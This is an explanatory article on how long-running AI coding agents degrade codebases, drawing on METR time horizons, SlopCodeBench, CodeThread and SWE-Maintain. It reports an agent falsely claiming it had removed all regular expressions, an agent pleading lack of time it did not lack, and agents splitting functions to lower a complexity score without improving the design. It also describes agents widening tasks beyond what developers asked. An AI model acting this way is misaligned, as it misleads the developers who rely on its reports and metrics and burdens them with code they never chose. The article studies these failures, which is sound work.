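# Why long-running AI coding agents build without a plan, and how they can be supervised

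## What a coding agent does on a long task, and what goes wrong

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, writing code and running commands until it decides it is done or someone stops it. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are widely used examples. Programmers first gave these tools small jobs, such as fixing a bug or writing a function, and watched them work. Many now leave agents running for hours, or across hundreds of sessions spread over weeks, on software that has to keep working afterwards. This often produces a program that runs, at least for a while, but that nobody designed.

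### The loop and the software around it

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a button to a billing program so users can export their invoices as a spreadsheet. The model can only produce text, so it works on the project by writing requests to open a file, replace certain lines or run a command. A surrounding program carries out each request and returns the result as more text. The agent might search the project for the code that handles invoices, read three files, write an export function, run it, get an error message and edit the function. After each result, the model either makes another request, which continues the run, or writes a closing message to the developer, which ends it. This loop works even if nobody has told the agent what a finished job looks like.

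Engineers call the program around the model the harness. It supplies the model's instructions, tools, permissions and checks, and it runs the loop. OpenAI's post on harness engineering describes an elaborate one in which Codex operates a running app through a browser's developer tools. The agent records the app's state before and after using part of the interface, watches what happens inside the app, applies a fix, restarts the app and repeats the process until the check passes. It can also query logs and performance measurements, so a developer can ask it to make the service start in under 800 milliseconds. The agent can measure whether it has met that target, but it has no such number for a request like "keep the code well organised".

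Everything that passes through the loop, including instructions, files and error messages, takes up room in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at one time. A long job overflows the window, and the harness can then do one of two things, both of which lose detail. It can replace the earlier parts of the session with a summary and carry on, which engineers call compaction. Or it can do a context reset, which ends the session and starts a new one with only the notes that someone, possibly the agent itself, wrote for it.

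Agents also rely on two older programming tools, tests and version control. A test is a small program that runs part of the code and checks the result against the expected one. For example, a test might export three invoices and check that the spreadsheet has three rows. Programmers rerun old tests after every change to catch regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work. Version control keeps a history of snapshots, or saved states of the code, that a developer can return to. Saving a snapshot is called a "commit".

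Neither tool detects technical debt, the later work that a shortcut creates. If the agent copies the program's tax calculation into the new export function instead of having both share one version, it saves a few minutes and every test passes. But when the tax rules change, somebody has to know to update both copies.

### How long agents can work

Performance on long tasks is usually measured by the 50% time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs the agent six times on each task,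 then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. That 50% is an average across tasks, and the agent's success rate on individual tasks can be very different. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

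The 2025 paper estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They also found that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

The doubling time is more certain than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62. The newer figure may well be less reliable than the older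 ones, because most of the human times in the new task set are estimates, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

METR says the horizon measures how difficult a task is, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works alone for 27 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. But a harness can keep an agent going for far longer than any horizon by starting it on one task after another. Sam Schillace, writing on a Microsoft site, describes a loop of this kind that built a word processor. In each session, the agent reads a file recording the state of the project, picks the next thing to build, builds it, tests it, commits it and stops. Over 39 days the loop ran 565 sessions, made 3,706 commits and produced about 350,000 lines of code, or some 9,000 a day.

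METR would not count that as one enormous task, because its rules treat a thousand one-hour maths problems solved in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times. But in software, each finished piece stays in the codebase and the next piece has to fit around it. A horizon measured on separate, self-contained tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent copes with 3,000 of its own earlier commits.

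The time horizon is also a poor guide to work that no program can score. METR's tasks are well specified and mostly scored automatically, and METR found that agents perform substantially worse when the scoring covers the whole of the work. Horizons also differ greatly between fields. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put them 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that require looking at a computer screen. Even within software the results are uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured agents on the company's own research work, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they completed without help 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. They handled 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). A horizon of 27 hours therefore doesn't mean that a manager can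 leave an agent alone with the company's main product for three days.

### Unplanned growth

Coding agents left running on a shared codebase are prone to unplanned growth, meaning they keep adding code without a design, a limit on scope or a clear point at which to stop. As the task widens, they keep building when they should revise, and the structure of the code decays.

In the billing example, the agent would be widening the task if the developer asked for a spreadsheet button and it also built a PDF export, a settings page to choose between them, and support for a file format that no customer uses. Any of these additions might be welcome, but the developer didn't choose them, and somebody now has to maintain the code. A loop like Schillace's, which picks its own next thing to build, has plenty of chances to widen a task this way unless someone has written down where the task ends.

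*Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, a first-person account on a New York University site, gives a small example of an agent building instead of revising. The programmer spent at least 15 hours a day working with agents, mainly Claude Code, on a program to analyse code in a specialised language. The models were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, both since overtaken by newer ones. The agent used regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, to decide whether a word was a variable, a theorem or a definition. It recognised that such patterns cannot settle this in general, but it added more rules of thumb, such as treating any word of fewer than three characters as a variable. When asked for the root cause of a bug, the agent could sometimes identify it, but then it often said that a proper fix would be a lot of work and patched the symptom further down.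 The programmer warns that a project can reach 2,000 lines this way before anyone notices that most of them duplicate other code.

As patches like this accumulate, the program loses its structure. One function fills up with special cases, the same rule is repeated in four places, and nobody can tell which part of the program is responsible for what. The next change is then harder to make properly, and another patch becomes the easier option. SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents must repeatedly extend their own code, measures this decay.

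The evidence suggests that these problems come from agents not looking for better designs, rather than from weak programming. Each change may do what the request said and pass every test. In the New York University account, the agent that piled up patterns did not look for a better design on its own, but it could implement one efficiently once the programmer had sketched it in very general terms. The programmer estimated that the project would have taken about a month without agents. Making agents better at individual changes will not necessarily fix the problem, and could even make patterns pile up faster.

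Unplanned growth also doesn't require deliberate misbehaviour, such as sabotage or the pursuit of a hidden aim. An agent can ruin a codebase while honestly trying to fulfil each request. In practice, honest failure and misbehaviour are not always easy to tell apart. The agent in *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* was told to remove every regular expression, but it left some in place and reported that it had removed them all. Whatever its cause, a false report like that makes the decay harder to spot, but the duplicated code and accumulated rules would have been there anyway.

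Agents also fail in the opposite direction, by stopping early or building too little. In the same account, Codex kept reporting that it was "running out of time" with plenty of its context window left. The word processor from Schillace's loop lacked the ruler and margin controls that users would expect at the top of the page.

### The HumanLayer codebase

HumanLayer, a San Francisco company that makes developer tools, let one of its own projects grow without a plan. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy* (2026), Alex Salkever's profile of the company's founder, the team ran a lightly supervised "software factory" for three or four months. PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* describes a software factory as a set of automated systems and guardrails that let agents test and release software on their own. HumanLayer's team deliberately left questionable code in place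 to see whether the agents could recover from it.

The codebase grew to between 30,000 and 40,000 lines, centred on what the profile quotes as an "insanely complicated state machine". A state machine is a common and often sensible design in which a program is always in one of a fixed set of conditions, such as waiting, running or failed, with rules for moving between them. This one ran across four Unix processes (programs running side by side), which exchanged messages through sockets (connections used by networked programs), standard input and output (plain streams of text) and an event bus (a shared channel where one part of a system posts notices for the others). A designer may have good reasons to use any one of these channels, but it is hard to think of a reason to use all of them at once. Each was probably added to solve an immediate problem, and nobody went back to choose between them.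 HumanLayer eventually archived the entire codebase.

Size alone does not explain the outcome. Schillace's loop produced roughly ten times as much code in less than half the time, and by Schillace's account the code worked, although it took four attempts to get a loop that could do it. HumanLayer's team could no longer tolerate how its code was organized. Horthy's explanation is that agents imitate the existing code they read, so one poor decision becomes a precedent for the next. If so, the decision to leave bad code in place made things worse than they would be for a team that cleaned up as it went, and the case shows what happens when a team is more careless than most.

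Horthy also has a business that depends on the story's lesson. HumanLayer promises customers in its listing at the start-up investor Y Combinator that they can "Ship 2-3x faster without AI slopping up your codebase", and AI Engineer's *Harness Engineering is not Enough* describes the company's method as research on the codebase, plans that people review, and human checkpoints. The profile also publicizes a talk by Horthy at the foundation's conference. The story may still be true, and a founder gives up something by admitting that he threw away months of work. It shows that unplanned growth can ruin a real codebase, but one company's account of one project cannot show how often that happens. It also falls well short of supporting the larger claim that PostHog attributes to Horthy, that no amount of work on the harness will ever make software factories succeed at scale.

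The suspected causes lie partly in the model and partly in its surroundings. Agents tend to do more than they were asked to, they lose track of the plan as the context window fills, and both their training and their tests reward changes that work now over designs that will last. Developers have responded with written plans and specifications, separate agents that judge the work, automatic checks with scheduled clean-up, and human review backed by limits on what an agent may do and how long it may run.

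## How an agent's code decays as it extends its own work

Unlike the accounts of HumanLayer's codebase, *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured how code got worse, and did so under controlled conditions. It had 15 models build 36 programs over 196 stages and analysed the code after each stage. In about three quarters of the runs, the code ended up more tangled and more repetitive than it started. Older articles describe the benchmark's first version, which had 20 problems and 93 stages, so their numbers differ from the revised paper's.

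### How SlopCodeBench works

Most coding benchmarks give an agent one task, test the result and discard the code, so a bad design never makes later work harder. Each SlopCodeBench problem has three to eight stages. In the first, the agent gets an empty folder and a written specification. In each later stage, it gets a new specification that extends the program, along with its code from the previous stage. SlopCodeBench never replaces that code with a clean solution, so the agent has to build on its own earlier decisions.

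The specifications describe only what a user of the program could observe, such as the commands it accepts and the output it prints. They don't name any internal functions or files, because that would give away part of the design. The agent gets a few examples but never sees the tests, so it has to work out the edge cases from the specifications.

Each stage also starts a fresh session, which keeps the working folder but not the earlier conversation, command history or installed packages. The agent's context is therefore reset, and it has no notes unless it left some in the folder. The main prompt contains only instructions to implement the specification completely and to keep a list of the outside packages used. The models ran in the harnesses that developers use, such as Claude Code and Codex.

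One of the problems is to write a program that searches code. At stage 1 it has to search Python files for an exact piece of text or a regular expression, and print the location of every match. Stage 2 adds JavaScript and C++. Stage 3 adds structural patterns, in which a placeholder can stand for any piece of code. For instance, the pattern `print($X)` would find every call to `print`, whatever is in the brackets. Regular expressions can't do this reliably, so the program now has to parse the code it searches. Stage 4 adds more elaborate rules and automatic fixes, and stage 5 adds Go, Rust and Java.

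An agent that keeps its language-specific code in one place can add the new languages at stages 2 and 5 fairly easily. If it has put Python-specific code in the middle of the search loop, it must either restructure the program or patch it at both stages. Like most programmers, the agent can't know at stage 1 what later stages will require. But the first specification does contain a hint, because each rule has an optional list of languages even though Python is the only one allowed.

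The researchers wrote all the problems by hand because the histories of real projects mix the changes that add a feature with too many unrelated ones, project lead Gabriel Orlanski said in an interview (Snorkel AI's *SlopCodeBench*, 2026). They also dropped any problem that leading agents could solve in a single attempt. The low scores therefore partly reflect this selection and are weak evidence of how often agents fail at ordinary work.

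There are three main scores for correctness. A stage counts as strictly solved if the program passes every test, including those from earlier stages. It counts as solved in isolation if the program passes all the new tests, even if it fails earlier ones. The core score is the most lenient and requires only the behaviour that the specification explicitly states or shows.

### Measuring erosion and verbosity

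Orlanski and colleagues also added two measures of the code itself. The first, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overly complex functions. It combines two older measures. Cyclomatic complexity (CC) is the number of independent paths through a function. A function that runs straight from top to bottom has a CC of 1, and each decision, such as an "if" or a loop, adds one. Source lines of code (SLOC) is the number of lines, excluding blanks and comments. In an example from CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, a function for computing square roots has a single loop, so its CC is 2, and its SLOC is 7.

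Each function then gets a "mass":

mass = CC × √SLOC

Doubling a function's CC doubles its mass, but doubling its length raises the mass by only about 40%, because mass depends on the square root of length. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a CC above 10. It ranges from 0, when no function is that complex, to 1, when all of them are.

Suppose a program has three functions, and the next feature could go either into the biggest of them or into a new function of its own:

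| Program | Functions (CC, SLOC) | Masses | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | (4, 16), (6, 25), (12, 36) | 16, 30, 72 | 72 / 118 = 0.61 |
| Feature patched into the third function | (4, 16), (6, 25), (18, 64) | 16, 30, 144 | 144 / 190 = 0.76 |
| Feature in a new function | (4, 16), (6, 25), (12, 36), (6, 25) | 16, 30, 72, 30 | 72 / 148 = 0.49 |

Both versions might pass the same tests, but a programmer changing anything in the third function of the patched version has to understand 18 paths through 64 lines.

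The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy. A program finds the duplicates by looking for blocks of code with the same structure, and 137 pattern rules pick out the wordy lines. A line that is both counts once, so if 200 lines of code include 50 wordy lines and 30 duplicated ones, with 10 lines in both groups, the verbosity is 70 / 200, or 0.35.

Some of the rules are matters of taste. One sample on the benchmark's website flags "a < b and b < c" because Python allows "a < b < c". This matters much less than having the same tax calculation in two places, but both add to the score in proportion to the lines they cover.

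### What happened to the code

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a CC of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Some of that increase came from the programs getting bigger, but erosion is measured as a share, so growth alone would not raise it. The average CC of each program's most complex function also rose, from 27.5 to 69.

The clearest case is Opus 4.7's work on forge, a program that manages shared computing resources. At the first stage its `main()`, the function where the program starts, had 38 lines and a CC of 13. It used Python's standard tool to read command-line options and passed each command to the right function. By the eighth stage it had 240 lines and a CC of 92, so its mass was nearly 18 times larger. The agent had replaced the standard tool with its own loop. Users can type each of seven options with either a space or an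 equals sign before the value, and the agent wrote a separate branch for every combination, which made fourteen nearly identical branches. It did not write a helper function to replace them in any of the eight stages.

Nearly all of the growth in verbosity came from copying. Duplication rose by 96% over the course of a problem. The agents wrote wordy code from the start, but the density of wordy patterns rose by only 0.3%.

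The average cost of a stage grew by a factor of 2.2 from the first stage to the last. Costs would probably rise somewhat even in a well-designed program, because an agent has more code to read at later stages. The core pass rate fell from 64.6% to 35.5%, although later specifications may also be harder. No agent got through any problem without failing a test. GPT 5.5 had the best strict score, at 14.8% of stages. Opus 4.6 had the best core score, at 67.3%, which the paper's text wrongly credits to Opus 4.5.

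### Different models make different messes

The models go wrong in different ways, which averages don't show. Orlanski's blog post *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers* compares what several of them did at stage 3 of the code-search problem in the first version of the benchmark. By then, each program already went through the search rules and handled exact text and regular expressions, and the agent had to add structural patterns.

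GPT-5.2-Codex put the new feature into the existing function, which grew to more than 140 lines. The function looped through the list of rules twice and had four nearly identical blocks of code for recording a match. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max made the existing function skip structural patterns and handled them in a separate loop elsewhere, so a change to the output format would require edits in four places. Opus 4.5 did best, adding one branch to the existing function and putting the new logic in a separate class of about 300 lines. But the class returned incomplete results, so the calling code had to copy four fields to add a fifth, and the program parsed every pattern again for every file it searched.

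Orlanski would have written a loop of a few lines that passes the text to each rule, which then finds its own matches. That design looks obvious to someone who wrote the problem and knows the later stages. An agent at stage 1 might reasonably have chosen something simpler, but by stage 3 it had a good reason to change its design.

Opus 4.5 made a more avoidable mistake on another problem, a program that simulates digital circuits. Its single file grew from 627 lines to 5,204 over eight stages. At stage 3, it wrote a 65-line function for reading numbers. Stage 4 required the program to handle unknown values too, and the agent copied the whole function, with the same text patterns and many of the same error messages, into a 75-line version that allowed them. It did the same with the 150-line class that evaluates circuits. It then added more than 4,500 lines without merging the two number readers.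 The agent could have avoided this duplication without knowing future requirements, because the first function was already in the file.

A function like GPT-5.2-Codex's mostly raises the erosion score, while copying like Opus 4.5's mostly raises the verbosity score. The share of code that was copied ranged from about 9% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to nearly 25% for GLM-4.7.

In the Snorkel AI interview, Orlanski described other habits that neither measure captures well. Agents wrote their own code for reading spreadsheet files when a standard library would have worked, and they almost never deleted anything. One problem required a calculation at stage 5 that the agent had already written at stage 1, but Opus often rewrote it from scratch and got it wrong. These are one developer's impressions of models that are now about a year old, and he gave no counts.

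The fresh sessions may explain part of this. *Reading the SlopCodeBench Paper* (2026), a commentary on the paper's first version, argues that an agent with no memory of its earlier choices patches the code because it can't tell which parts of the structure were deliberate. It adds that the agents got no design guidance and that nobody reviewed their work between stages. Its author, who has a rival method in which a person writes detailed design notes for each task, concludes that the benchmark shows what happens when a team leaves that work out.

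The agents' lack of memory between sessions does limit the results. Even Schillace's loop, which also starts each session afresh, has a file recording the state of the project, and SlopCodeBench's main prompt doesn't ask for one. But lack of memory is a poor explanation for the copied number reader. The agent must have been able to see the original to copy it so closely, and it didn't need to remember why it wrote the function to see that a second version was unnecessary. SlopCodeBench didn't test the same agents with their memory intact, so it doesn't show how much of the decay would remain.

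### Comparison with human code

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured human-written code in 473 Python repositories, ranging from hobby projects to major frameworks. The human code averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity. The agents' code averaged 0.68 and 0.44, which is 2.0 and 2.3 times as high. Hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars (GitHub's "likes") scored about the same as famous ones, so the gap doesn't come from comparing agents only with elite teams.

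The researchers also followed the human repositories over time, using up to 30 commits from each. Erosion rose in 53% of them (103 of the 196 this figure covers, out of 473 in total), compared with 77% of the agents' runs. Verbosity rose in 68% of the human repositories (256 of 378) and 75.5% of the agents' runs. The two groups differed more in speed. Per step, the agents' erosion rose about five times as fast as in the median human repository, and their verbosity about six and a half times as fast.

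The comparison of speeds is weaker than it looks, because the same change shifts both measures more in a small program. The patch in the worked example added 72 units of mass and raised erosion by 0.15. In a codebase with a mass of 10,000 and erosion of 0.34, the same patch would raise erosion by only about 0.005. The agents' programs were new and mostly small, while some of the repositories had up to two million lines. The steps also differ, since an agent's step is a new set of requirements and a human step is the gap between two randomly chosen commits.

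Even the comparison of levels is somewhat biased against the agents. The researchers based the rules for wordy code partly on what they had seen agents do and on complaints from social media, so the rules probably catch more of an agent's bad habits than a person's. The problems are also meant to put pressure on early design decisions, which ordinary projects may not face. And people tend to keep maintaining projects that are still in reasonable shape. A fairer test would give human programmers the same 36 problems under the same conditions, but the paper has no such group.

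A high score isn't always a sign of neglect, either. Hugging Face's Transformers library has a verbosity of 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps separate files for each type of model. SciPy, a widely used library for scientific computing, has an erosion of 0.44. Still, these problems are unlikely to account for the whole gap, because only 18 of the 473 repositories were more verbose than the average agent.

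### What newer models do better

The newest model in the paper was GPT 5.5. Snorkel AI, a data company that helps fund the benchmark, publishes later results on a leaderboard. The following figures come from the November 2026 copy of that leaderboard, *SlopCode Bench*, except for the human averages, which come from the paper. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much a model reasons.

| Model | Effort | Strictly solved | Core solved | Cost per stage | Erosion | Verbosity |
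|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | high | 14.8% | 66.8% | $1.51 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | medium | 14.8% | 66.3% | $1.33 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | extra high | 16.3% | 69.4% | $3.87 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Opus 5.5 | medium | 14.3% | 74.0% | $0.99 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Opus 5.5 | extra high | 12.8% | 71.9% | $4.17 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Fable 5.1 | extra high | 13.3% | 72.4% | $7.91 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
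| Human repositories | | | | | 0.34 | 0.19 |

Verbosity has improved the most. At extra-high effort, GPT-6 Astra's verbosity score is half of GPT 5.5's and slightly below the human average. Core scores have also risen, with Opus 5.5 reaching 74%, so agents now more often deliver what the specification explicitly requires.

Strict scores have hardly moved. The best one went from 14.8% to 16.3%, a difference of three stages out of 196 that could easily be luck. Erosion hasn't clearly improved either. GPT 5.5 did better than GPT-6 Astra at either setting, and Fable 5.1, the best of the newer models, is only slightly ahead of GPT 5.5. Erosion in Anthropic's models has fallen from 0.76 for Opus 4.7, but that model ran at high effort and the newer ones at extra high, so some of the improvement may come from the effort setting.

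Reasoning effort makes a big difference to the structure of the code. Going from medium to extra high lowered Opus 5.5's erosion from 0.70 to 0.50 and its verbosity from 0.35 to 0.24, but it cost about four times as much and the model solved slightly fewer stages. GPT-6 Astra's code also got tidier, though its two runs used different versions of Codex. More effort didn't clearly help GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model. Its erosion barely changed (0.79 to 0.75), and its share of duplicated lines rose from 2.5% to 20.3%. If a team compares two models at different effort settings, the results may mostly reflect the settings.

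The leaderboard's lowest erosion score, 0.28 for GPT 5.4, is misleading because it matches a run from the paper in which the prompt warned against sloppy code, and the table doesn't label it as such. With the plain prompt, the same model scored 0.51. Verbosity scores from different months aren't comparable either. Snorkel AI's October copy of the leaderboard gives GPT 5.5 a verbosity of 0.27 instead of 0.32, with the same erosion and cost, so the scoring seems to have changed.

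The leaderboard also has no runs of GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2, and it reports only averages over all stages, not the trend from one stage to the next. GPT-6 Astra clearly writes less repetitive code than its predecessors, but the averages can't rule out that its code decays as fast as theirs from a better starting point.

### Can an agent lower its score without improving the code?

The cutoff at a CC of 10 comes from Radon, a common tool for analysing Python code. A function with a CC of 10 adds nothing to the eroded share, but adding one more "if" makes the function's entire mass count towards it. The cutoff also doesn't measure readability. The first version of forge's `main()` was short and easy to follow, but it already counted as overly complex because its CC was 13.

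An agent can exploit this cutoff by splitting functions. In the worked example, the function with a CC of 12 contains eleven decisions. If the agent splits it into two functions with five and six decisions, their CCs are 6 and 7, and the program's erosion falls from 0.61 to zero even though the program still makes the same decisions.

In practice, agents seem to lower their erosion scores by splitting functions into smaller ones. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026) reports that erosion fell sharply when agents received feedback on the complexity of their code as they worked. The researchers then undid the splitting by moving each function used only once back into the code that called it. For three models (DeepSeek, GLM and Luna), only 8–18% of the reduction on SlopCodeBench remained. Splitting can still be useful, since a well-named function can make code much easier to read, and verbosity also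 improved for those three models. But a falling erosion score is weak evidence of a better design unless someone also checks where the complexity went.

Orlanski and colleagues tried cutoffs of 8 and 12 as well as 10, and different ways of weighting length, to check how well erosion predicts an agent's results and costs at the next stage. They didn't report whether, with a different cutoff, erosion would still rise in 77% of runs or still be twice the human level. The specifications would work for any language, but all of the runs were in Python, so the results may not carry over to languages with different conventions and tools.

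A high score also does not establish that messy code makes later changes fail. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly and traced the problems that agents leave for later agents mainly to earlier tests that were already failing.

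## What earlier agent code costs the next change

Messy code does little harm unless it makes the next change harder. Two controlled experiments tested whether it does by giving agents the same task twice, once on human-written code and once on agent-written code. In both, agents solved fewer tasks when they built on agent-written code. The researchers disagree about why, and studies of real projects have found more mixed results.

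### The same task on human-written and agent-written code

CodeThread, the framework behind *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026), turns one benchmark task into two. In the original task, an agent gets a real project as it stood before a developer fixed a problem, and the agent has to fix that problem. Before that task, CodeThread deletes the contents of the functions involved, keeps their names and inputs, and has an agent rewrite them from a description. The same model then tries to fix the original problem in two versions of the project, one with the developers' functions and one with the agent's.

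The agent's version is included only if it passes every test of the project's existing behaviour and does not already fix the problem. Judged by the tests, the two versions are equally good starting points, so if the model does worse on one, the likely cause is something in the functions that the tests don't detect.

Patel and colleagues ran CodeThread on four benchmarks with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. In 12 of the 16 model-benchmark combinations, the model solved fewer tasks on agent-written code than on human-written code, with drops of 1 to 13 percentage points. The largest drop was GLM 4.7's on SWE-Bench Pro, from 45.2% to 32.0%. One combination showed no difference, and in the other three the model solved more tasks on agent-written code. An earlier abstract, *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, reports that agent-written code "consistently"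 led to more failures, which is a little stronger than the full results support.

The effect of agent-written code also depended on the kind of task. The table shows how the share of solved tasks changed, in percentage points, when the models worked on agent-written code. It covers the 406 tasks for which all four models have results.

| Follow-on task | Tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 | Average |
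|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 210 | −8 | 0 | −4 | −5 | −4 |
| New feature | 104 | −3 | −3 | −15 | −4 | −6 |
| Refactoring | 70 | −7 | +3 | −16 | −13 | −8 |
| Feature and refactoring | 22 | −5 | 0 | −18 | −5 | −7 |

On average, performance fell most on refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. But much of that drop came from GLM 4.7, and GPT-5 did slightly better at refactoring agent-written code.

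The two versions of a task led to different outcomes in 454 cases, and the human-written code was a better base than the agent-written code in 64% of them. Luck alone would rarely produce such an uneven split, but it probably decided many of the individual cases, because each model attempted each version only once.

Patel and colleagues then looked for what distinguished the cases where human-written code did better. They compared the two versions of the functions on four standard measures of complexity and length, including cyclomatic complexity, but none predicted which version would do better. The odds that the human-written version would be the better base were 1.83 times as high when the agent had changed how a function checked its inputs or handled errors.

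Suppose a developer's billing function stops with an error when a customer has no tax number, while the agent's version leaves the field blank. Both versions pass the tests if none covers missing tax numbers. Later, someone asks for a warning about incomplete invoices. A few lines that catch the existing error would be enough in the developer's version, but they would do nothing in the agent's version because it raises no error.

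Changes like this explain only part of the gap. Patel and colleagues used a language model to judge the causes of 262 of the failures on agent-written code, and attributed 20.6% of them to altered checks or error handling. The cause of most of the others is unknown. The effect of cyclomatic complexity is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval covered odds ratios from 0.53 to 1.61, so the true effect could be sizeable in either direction.

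Newer models have overtaken the four in CodeThread, none of which solved even half of its SWE-Bench Pro tasks, whoever had written the code. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that the strongest systems now fail fewer than 1% of the tasks in a corrected version of that benchmark. GLM 4.7's 13-point drop is therefore a poor guide to what current models would lose.

### When the earlier work is already wrong

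Pan and colleagues' benchmark, SWE-Maintain, keeps agent-written code that fails the existing tests, whereas CodeThread discards it. SWE-Maintain has 100 sequences of three real changes each, taken from 50 Python projects. An agent attempts each later change twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own, including any that went wrong. Each attempt starts in a fresh session, so only the code carries over. The researchers tested five agent systems, including Claude Code, with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This gave them 1,996 pairs of attempts.

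Agents' success rate on later changes was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work. When all the tests for earlier changes also had to pass, the success rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6%. The gap on the new task alone grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because at the first change, where both attempts start from identical code, the results differed by only 1.8 points, and in the opposite direction.

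In 68% of the pairs, the agent's own code was already failing tests for earlier changes when the new task began. Agents almost never repaired these failures. Only 1.9% of such attempts ended with every test passing, compared with 23.7% when agents started from the developers' code. They also completed the new task itself 7.6 percentage points less often.

When the agent's earlier code did pass, agents did no worse building on it than on the developers' code. Excluding tasks that the earlier changes had already solved, agents succeeded in 57.0% of attempts on their own code and 54.3% on the developers' code. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.5 to +6.1 points, so the true difference could be zero.

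In one of the projects, an agent had to change a program that reads lists of code changes from files so that it also accepted plain text. The agent split the text into lines but lost the line endings, which the program needed. In its next task, it found this code and repeated the mistake in another part of the program. When the same agent started that next task from the developer's version of the code, it completed the task correctly.

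Much of the 68% figure reflects work that agents never finished, rather than working software that they broke. Averaged over the ten combinations of system and model, agents completed only about 43% of the first changes, so more than half of the second changes began on top of a first change that had never worked. In 28% of the failing cases, the agent had produced no valid change in the previous step. The agents couldn't see the tests, so they had no direct way to find out that an earlier change had failed. A stronger model would complete more of the early changes, which should shrink the overall gap.

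Agents also break working features. *SWE-CI* (2026), a benchmark in which 20 models maintained codebases over many changes, reports that the models had particular trouble controlling regressions.

### Untidy structure or broken behaviour

Pan and colleagues conclude that agent-written code that passes the earlier tests is as good a base for later changes as the developers' own code. They advise teams to protect later maintenance by keeping the tests passing rather than by reviewing agents' code for "style or structural drift". CodeThread seems to contradict them, because the models did worse on agent-written code even though it passed the existing tests.

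The SWE-Maintain and CodeThread results are closer than they look. In SWE-Maintain, when the agent's code passed the earlier tests, the difference on the new task alone was −1.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6, so the drop could be nearly as large as CodeThread's average of 4 points for bug fixes. Altered error handling is also broken behaviour, even if no test covers it. Both experiments are consistent with later work suffering mainly when earlier code doesn't do what the rest of the program needs, whether or not a test catches it.

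Structure and behaviour are hard to separate, though, as another case from SWE-Maintain shows. A scheduling library had to work under Python 3, which no longer had the function `xrange`. The developer defined a replacement for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next one. The project later gained code that relied on the file-wide definition, and 8 of 10 tests then failed on the agent's version, in code unrelated to the new task. They failed because the agent's patch was too narrow, which the earlier tests had not detected.

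Neither experiment gave bad structure much chance to build up. In CodeThread, developers had already decided which functions the program needed and where to put them, and the agent only filled them in. In SWE-Maintain, the developers' own version of a typical change touched 17 lines in one file, and no sequence had more than three changes. By contrast, Opus 4.5 built a 5,204-line file over eight stages of SlopCodeBench. To measure the effect of structure alone, researchers could tidy a program like that one without changing its behaviour, then give agents the same next task on both versions.

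Untidy structure may also cause more trouble for people than for agents. CodeThread did not test people working on agent-written code, because that would have required recruiting many developers. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared people using coding agents with people using chatbots. The agent users did better on the initial task, but they understood their code less and were no more accurate when extending it. They understood more when the agent had written simpler code. A team that expects its own programmers to take over the code therefore has a reason to care about structure, even if the next agent can work without it.

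### Longer chains of changes

*Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) describes SWE-STEPS, which strings together 3 to 11 pull requests at a time from the histories of six popular Python projects. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that a team can review before merging it into the shared code. The agent either made each change separately, starting from the developers' code, or made them in sequence, building on its own code and keeping the conversation so far.

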